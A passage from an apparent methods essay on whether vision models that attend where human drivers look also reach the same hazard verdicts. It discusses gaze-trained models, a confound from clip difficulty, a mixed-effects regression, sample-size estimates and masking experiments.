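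People judged 200 outputs from each version directly and found clearly invented or unrelated content in 41 descriptions from the original model and 28 from the gaze-trained one. If the two sets are treated as independent samples, a difference this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time. This is promising but not firm evidence that the gaze-trained model is more accurate.

As in the virtual city, gaze can reveal the answer, because people usually look at a cup before picking it up. A model that learns where wearers look therefore also learns something about what they will do next. Hazard judgements are different, because looking at a van does not reveal whether the driver considers it dangerous. The main experiments compare training with and without gaze, so they do not show how much of the gain would remain if the gaze data were shuffled or replaced with a map of the image centre.

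### Accuracy with another picture's gaze

Sarch and colleagues did include a shuffled control. They gave a large model an image, a question and a list of the places where a participant had looked, and asked it to write out reasoning that cited locations in the image. They then trained versions of a smaller model on these examples, varying how closely the reasoning had to follow the participant's gaze. They trained most versions further with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and used no gaze data. The gaze score is in bits per fixation, as before.

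| Training examples | Accuracy | Gaze score | Accuracy after reinforcement learning | Gaze score after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gaze | 64.2% | 0.71 | 68.8% | 0.99 |
| Every fixation explained | 55.9% | 1.04 | 65.3% | 1.03 |
| Every fixation explained, gaze from another example | 55.8% | 0.01 | not tested | not tested |
| Fixations with participants' spoken thoughts | 50.2% | 0.96 | 63.3% | 1.02 |
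| Selected fixations explained | 62.8% | 0.82 | 67.3% | 0.99 |
| Fixations as suggestions only | 65.3% | 0.84 | 68.8% | 1.15 |

When the model had to learn an explanation for every fixation, using gaze from another example removed almost all of its similarity to people's gaze but changed accuracy by only 0.1 points. The model could therefore cite places unrelated to people's gaze and answer just as well. Either the cited places had little to do with how it reached its answers, or having to explain every fixation affected accuracy so much that it hid any effect of which places were cited. Sarch and colleagues found that models trained this way often re-examined the same evidence and got stuck in loops.

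The correlation between accuracy and gaze score also changed sign when similarity was raised on purpose. It was 0.83 across the five versions described earlier, which were trained without gaze, and −0.77 across the five versions in this table that did not use shuffled gaze, measured before reinforcement learning. Five versions are too few for a precise estimate, but the change of sign shows why a correlation across models cannot be used to predict what gaze training will do.

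The best results came from treating fixations as suggestions that the large model could ignore or add to. Before reinforcement learning, this version was 1.1 points more accurate than the one without gaze. Most of the advantage came from visual search, where it was 3 points ahead, but it was slightly behind on charts. After reinforcement learning, the two versions were equally accurate overall, although the gaze-trained version still had the higher gaze score. No version of this method used shuffled gaze, so the early advantage might not depend on the gaze belonging to the right image.

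Rewarding correct answers also raised the gaze score of the version without gaze training, from 0.71 to 0.99. This increase was more than twice the difference that gaze suggestions had made before reinforcement learning. A model can apparently learn to cite the places people look at because those places help it answer.

Gaze training did have a lasting effect on the model's reasoning. The location it cited was on or near the object in question 84.1% of the time, compared with 79.8% without gaze training. The gaze-trained model also explored more of the image before answering, while the other did more checking of answers it had already reached. These differences are useful to someone checking the model's work, but they did not make its answers more accurate. Sarch and colleagues did not test whether its answers matched the participants' more often.

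They also point to several radiology models from 2026 that learn from the order of fixations. Radiology is a demanding test of this approach because gaze alone would teach a model which shadows to examine but not which to report as nodules.

### Better answers without more human judgement

Gaze training can help in the same way as other kinds of regularisation, by restricting a model during training so that it does not fit accidental patterns in the data. For example, drivers rarely look at puddles, so a gaze penalty discourages the model from using the wet road as a shortcut and pushes it towards other cues.

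Linear regression shows how large the benefit can be. With n training examples, p inputs and noise of variance σ², fitting the noise adds an average error of about

σ²p / n

With 1,000 clips and 196 patches as inputs, the formula gives 0.196σ². If guidance reduces the inputs to 20 relevant patches, the result falls to 0.02σ². Under this formula, gaze, an object detector or an engineer's list would help equally if they picked out the same patches.

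The results from AEGIS fit this explanation. In the town used for training, the agents with and without gaze guidance both succeeded on 71% of left turns. In the new town, the guided agent succeeded on 65% and the unguided agent on 33%. Zhuang and colleagues themselves describe the penalty as regularisation. Their guided agent's attention also differed from people's, with 33.5% going to cars in the left-turn scenario, compared with 22% in the human maps.

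When people are accurate, making a model more accurate usually brings its judgements closer to theirs. On early accident clips it can have the opposite effect, because a model trained on where drivers look may learn to recognise danger from those places sooner than the drivers do. Suppose 15% of drivers answer "accident" on these clips, and gaze training raises the share of clips the model correctly labels "accident" from 40% to 60%. If the model's answers are otherwise unrelated to the drivers', its agreement with a typical driver falls from 57% to 43%.

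Gaze training also doesn't remove differences in thresholds. If a driver and a model answer "accident" at different levels of risk, they will still disagree on some clips, even if training has made their attention maps identical. Removing this difference would require training the model on people's verdicts, or on how they weigh a missed accident against a false alarm.

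## A test that could separate the three answers

No driving study so far has reported, clip by clip, both how closely a model's attention matched a driver's and whether the two gave the same verdict. Research on answering questions about photographs has come closer. *Attention in Reasoning* (2022) recorded gaze and answers from the same 20 people and compared the gaze behind right and wrong answers. The bias towards the centre of the picture was almost identical in both (r = 0.997), so it did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *VQA-MHUG* (Sood, Kögel and colleagues, 2021) recorded the gaze of 49 people and found that five models all performed better when their attention to the words of the question was more like people's. Both studies scored answers for accuracy, not for agreement with people.

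*On the Cognition of Visual Question Answering Models and Human Intelligence* (2023) did examine attention and agreement together, but on only 20 image-question pairs. In about four of them, the model both attended to the right place by human standards and gave the majority's answer. The 95% interval around 4 in 20 runs from 8% to 42%, and we can't tell from the count alone whether agreement was more common where attention matched.

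In a driving version of this test, about thirty licensed drivers and several models would judge the same clips, one from each video. Clips that end about 1.5 seconds before the event would work well, because Ryu and Wallraven's drivers had an F1 score of 0.73 at that point. That is close to the 75% accuracy that Klein and colleagues recommend for comparing two observers' errors. Klein and colleagues advise against accuracy above 90%, which leaves too few errors to compare.

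Every driver and model would answer "accident" or "no accident" and give the probability of an accident from 0 to 100, so that the researchers could identify differences in how high that probability must be before each one answers "accident". An eye tracker would record the drivers' gaze on every clip, and the researchers would choose the method for drawing the models' maps beforehand, using other clips.

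### Why a raw correlation misleads

Suppose 50 of 100 clips are easy and 50 are hard. Each easy clip has one obvious hazard that most observers look at, so attention similarity is high on 80% of the easy clips, and the model and driver agree on 90%. On the hard clips, similarity is high on 20%, and the model and driver agree on 50%. Within each set, agreement is equally common whether similarity is high or low.

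| Clips with the same verdict | High similarity | Low similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Easy clips | 36 of 40 (90%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Hard clips | 5 of 10 (50%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| All clips | 41 of 50 (82%) | 29 of 50 (58%) |

A researcher who pooled the clips would find a gap of 24 percentage points and a correlation of 0.26, significant at the 1% level, but both would come entirely from differences in the clips' difficulty.

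Difficulty affects both people and models in real data. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) compared human raters with four models that grade French essays by proficiency. The raters agreed exactly on 78% of the essays that all four models graded correctly, and on 63% of those that all four got wrong. Some essays are harder to grade, which explains this gap without any role for visual attention.

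### The regression

To remove the effect of difficulty, researchers need to compare clips that are equally hard. A logistic regression can do this for several such factors at once. Let P be the probability that model m and driver j give the same verdict on clip i. Then

log[P / (1 − P)] = β₀ + β₁Sᵢⱼₘ + β₂Dᵢ + β₃Cᵢ + β₄Aₘ + uᵢ + vₘ + wⱼ

The left side is the log-odds of agreement, where the odds are the chance of agreeing divided by the chance of disagreeing. On the right:

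- S is the similarity between the model's map and the driver's gaze, in standard deviations.
- D is the clip's difficulty, measured as the share of the other drivers who got it wrong.
- C is the human consensus, the share of the other drivers who gave the most common answer.
- A is the model's accuracy on a separate set of clips.
- u, v and w are random effects, which allow each clip, model and driver to have more or less agreement than the other terms predict.

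Difficulty differs from consensus because most drivers may agree on the wrong answer, as on early accident clips. A more accurate model should therefore agree with drivers more often on easy clips and less often on clips that most drivers get wrong, so the regression also needs a term for the product of A and D.

The accuracy term is there because accurate observers often agree even if their errors are unrelated. But accuracy does not fully determine which errors observers make. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, 34 of 45 models recognised silhouettes more accurately than people did, but only four of those 34 matched people's errors as closely as people matched one another's.

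The coefficient β₁ is the change in the log-odds of agreement when similarity rises by one standard deviation and everything else in the equation stays the same. If β₁ is 0.5, that rise multiplies the odds of agreement by e^0.5, or about 1.65, which would raise agreement from 60% to 71%, or from 90% to 94%. In the example with 100 clips, β₁ would be zero once the regression included difficulty.

With a random effect for each clip, β₁ describes what happens within a clip. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), which ran every medical case 20 times, reports this kind of within-case effect alongside the raw proportions over all cases. The two measures can differ, as they do in the 100 clips.

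But the random effect does not fully solve the problem, because it assumes that any difficulty the other terms miss is unrelated to attention similarity. A safer method is to split S into two parts, the average similarity on the clip and each pair's departure from that average. The coefficient on the second part compares pairs of observers on the same clip, so the clip's difficulty cannot explain it. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends comparisons on the same items for this reason. It also advises letting an effect vary between groups where that is plausible, as it is here, because attention may well matter more for one model than for another. With only about five models, giving each its own fixed starting level would be better than estimating a random effect from so few values. The accuracy term then drops out, because accuracy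 is constant within a model.

Controlling for consensus can also hide some of the effect. If drivers agree because they all looked at the van, their consensus is partly a result of shared attention. The researchers should report β₁ with and without the consensus term.

### Pairs of drivers as the benchmark

A β₁ of 0.2 may be as large as the link gets among people, even though it looks small. The researchers can check this by fitting the same regression with a second driver in place of the model. *Physion* (2021), a study of how people and models predict physical events in videos, planned this kind of comparison for verdicts. It calculates kappa between a model and each participant, then compares the average with the average kappa between participants.

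If β₁ is 0.2 both for pairs of drivers and for model-driver pairs, attention similarity is as informative about agreement between a model and a driver as about agreement between two drivers. If β₁ is 0.6 for pairs of drivers and zero for model-driver pairs, drivers with similar gaze tend to reach similar verdicts, but a model whose attention map resembles a driver's gaze is no more likely to agree with that driver. If β₁ is zero for both, similar gaze does not go with similar verdicts even among drivers, so there is little reason to expect the link in models. Ryu and Wallraven's recordings already contain the gaze and verdicts needed to run the test on pairs of drivers.

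Gaze from a single two-second viewing is noisy, and noise biases β₁ towards zero. Comparing two drivers involves two noisy gaze maps, while comparing a model with a driver involves only one, so the benchmark may be too low. The researchers could estimate the noise and correct for it by showing each driver some of the clips twice.

### How many clips

Suppose model and driver agree on 70% of clips with high similarity and 60% of clips with low similarity. The number of independent clips needed in each group is about

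n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With p₁ = 0.7 and p₂ = 0.6, this is 7.84 × 0.45 / 0.01, or about 353 clips per group. One clip per video then means 706 videos, seven times as many as in Attention-DADA.

Adjusting for difficulty raises the number of clips required. In the 100 clips above, similarity and difficulty correlate at 0.6, so only 1 − 0.6² = 64% of the variation in similarity is independent of difficulty. The requirement becomes roughly 353 / 0.64 = 552 clips per group, or 1,104 in total. Klein and colleagues used a different method and recommend a similar number, at least 1,000 trials per observer.

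Taking several clips from each video requires fewer videos but more viewing time. With five clips per video and a correlation of 0.5 between them, correcting for this dependence raises the number of clips needed from 353 to 1,059, taken from 212 videos. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), whose test items are grouped by medical question, makes the same correction. It also resamples whole medical questions to calculate confidence intervals, and a driving study should likewise resample whole videos.

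Adding clips would improve the test more than adding drivers. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) fitted a regression with random effects to 3,840 judgements by 240 people who received AI advice about vehicle listings. The judgements hardly varied between people (a standard deviation of 0.0004 in log-odds) but varied a great deal between listings (0.929). If clips varied as much as the listings did, and agreement on the average clip were 70%, agreement on a clip one standard deviation above average would be 86%. A hundred more drivers watching the same clips would then barely improve the estimate of agreement on new clips.

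The formula ignores most of this structure, so 353 is only a starting figure. Researchers can get a more reliable one by simulating many sets of verdicts with a known β₁, running the full regression on each set, and counting how often it detects the effect. *Generative AI as a Safety Net for Survey Question Refinement* (2025) did this for 200 to 350 survey questions, trying several effect sizes because no earlier work indicated which to expect.

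### Covering what people or models attend to

Even a well-adjusted regression cannot show that attention to a region affected the verdict, so the second arm of the study would mask parts of each clip and record how the verdicts change. The fifth of the frame that drivers looked at most and the fifth where the model's map is highest would define four regions: those attended to by both, by drivers only, by the model only, and by neither. Each mask would cover the same area, perhaps 5% of the frame, because a larger mask removes more evidence wherever it is.

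The closest precedent is Murlidaran and Eckstein's (2026) *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI*. They masked about a third of each of 200 images, in three different positions, and asked people and nine models to describe what remained. They recorded a "spatial dependence error" when the masks that most changed a model's descriptions differed from those that most changed people's. These errors persist in recent models, although other kinds have almost disappeared.

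The models' descriptions scored 0.71 for similarity in meaning to the best human description on images without errors, 0.56 where a model relied on different regions, and about 0.4 where it missed, misidentified or invented an object. Relying on different regions may therefore reduce agreement, though less than failing to recognise what is there. But the gap between 0.71 and 0.56 could instead arise in the same way as the gap in the 100 clips, because the averages combine models from 2017 to 2025, and the older models both relied on different regions more often and wrote worse descriptions. Each comparison of regions also rests on only three masks, so chance will have produced some of the errors.

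Murlidaran and Eckstein showed each person only one version of an image, so that nobody could remember what was under the mask. A test that did the same with four masked versions and one uncovered version would need 150 drivers to get 30 verdicts on each version.

Masks can reveal information about the objects they hide. *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (2025) points out that a mask cut exactly to an object's outline may leave a recognisable silhouette, while a rectangle may hide neighbouring objects. In video, a mask that follows a van also reveals the van's path. The mask could stay still and cover the whole path, or an image generator could fill in the background, as *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) did with photographs.

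The four regions will also differ in content. Drivers look at vehicles, so the region that nobody attends to may be mostly sky, and covering sky is a weak control. Covering a parked car of similar size is a better one. *VLA-Trace* (2026) covered parts of the images that guide robots and interpreted each drop in performance in light of what the mask hid and what replaced it.

If a model performs worse after masking, this does not necessarily show that it normally uses what was masked. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) raises this problem for experiments that block connections inside a model, and adds a test that swaps in the model's internal activity from a different input. The equivalent for a driving clip would be to replace the van pulling out with the same van standing still. If a clip has several signs of danger, the researchers would also have to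 mask them together.

This arm needs fewer clips because each clip is compared with itself. Suppose covering the model-only region changes the model's verdict on 20% of clips, and covering the region that neither the model nor people attend to changes it on 10%. If the two kinds of change are independent, about 200 clips would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### What each answer predicts

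| View | Regression | Masking | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared attention leads to shared judgement | β₁ is clearly positive, and similar for model–driver and driver–driver pairs | Covering the shared region changes both verdicts most; covering the drivers-only region changes mainly the drivers' | β₁ is near zero although masking confirms the maps |
| Attention and verdict can come apart | β₁ is small for both kinds of pair | Covering the shared region changes both observers' estimates, but by different amounts or in different directions | β₁ is large within clips for both kinds of pair |
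| The maps do not show what the model used | β₁ is near zero for models, or depends on how the researcher draws the map | Covering the model-only region has no more effect on the model than covering the region neither attends to | Covering the model-only region has a large effect whichever map defines it |

A β₁ near zero for models fits both of the last two views, so the masks are most useful in that case. If covering the model-only region often changes the model's verdict, the map shows something the model used, and the near-zero β₁ suggests that attending to the same regions as people does not make the model more likely to agree with them. If covering it changes nothing, β₁ is little evidence about whether shared evidence leads to agreement, because S did not measure shared evidence.

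The researchers could then replace S with the similarity between the masks' effects on the driver and on the model. If this measure predicts agreement where the maps did not, then relying on the same evidence does lead to shared judgement, and the maps are a poor record of that evidence. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) gives some reason to expect this result. In 17 models that completed sequences of symbols, the heads whose attention best matched human gaze were not the ones that computed the answer. The heads that computed it often attended to the same symbol, so the location of attention could not distinguish them from heads that did not.

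A positive β₁ could also have more than one explanation. If model and driver agree more often when their maps match, but covering the shared region changes neither judgement, an uncontrolled difference between clips probably explains the link. If shared attention leads to shared judgement, β₁ should also be larger when one region holds all the evidence than when a van and a cyclist both indicate the danger. Equal slopes in the two kinds of clip would count against that view.

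The probabilities help to explain why observers with similar attention disagree. If their probabilities match but their verdicts differ, they have different thresholds. If the probabilities differ too, they interpreted the same evidence differently, or one of them failed to recognise it.

An imprecise estimate would not count against any of the three views. If similarity follows a bell curve, 70% agreement in the half of the clips with higher similarity and 60% in the other half corresponds to a β₁ of about 0.28. A study with an 80% chance of detecting this effect would have a 95% interval of about 0.2 on either side of its estimate. If the estimate were zero, the interval would exclude an increase in agreement from 60% to more than about 65% per standard deviation of similarity, but a smaller effect would remain possible.
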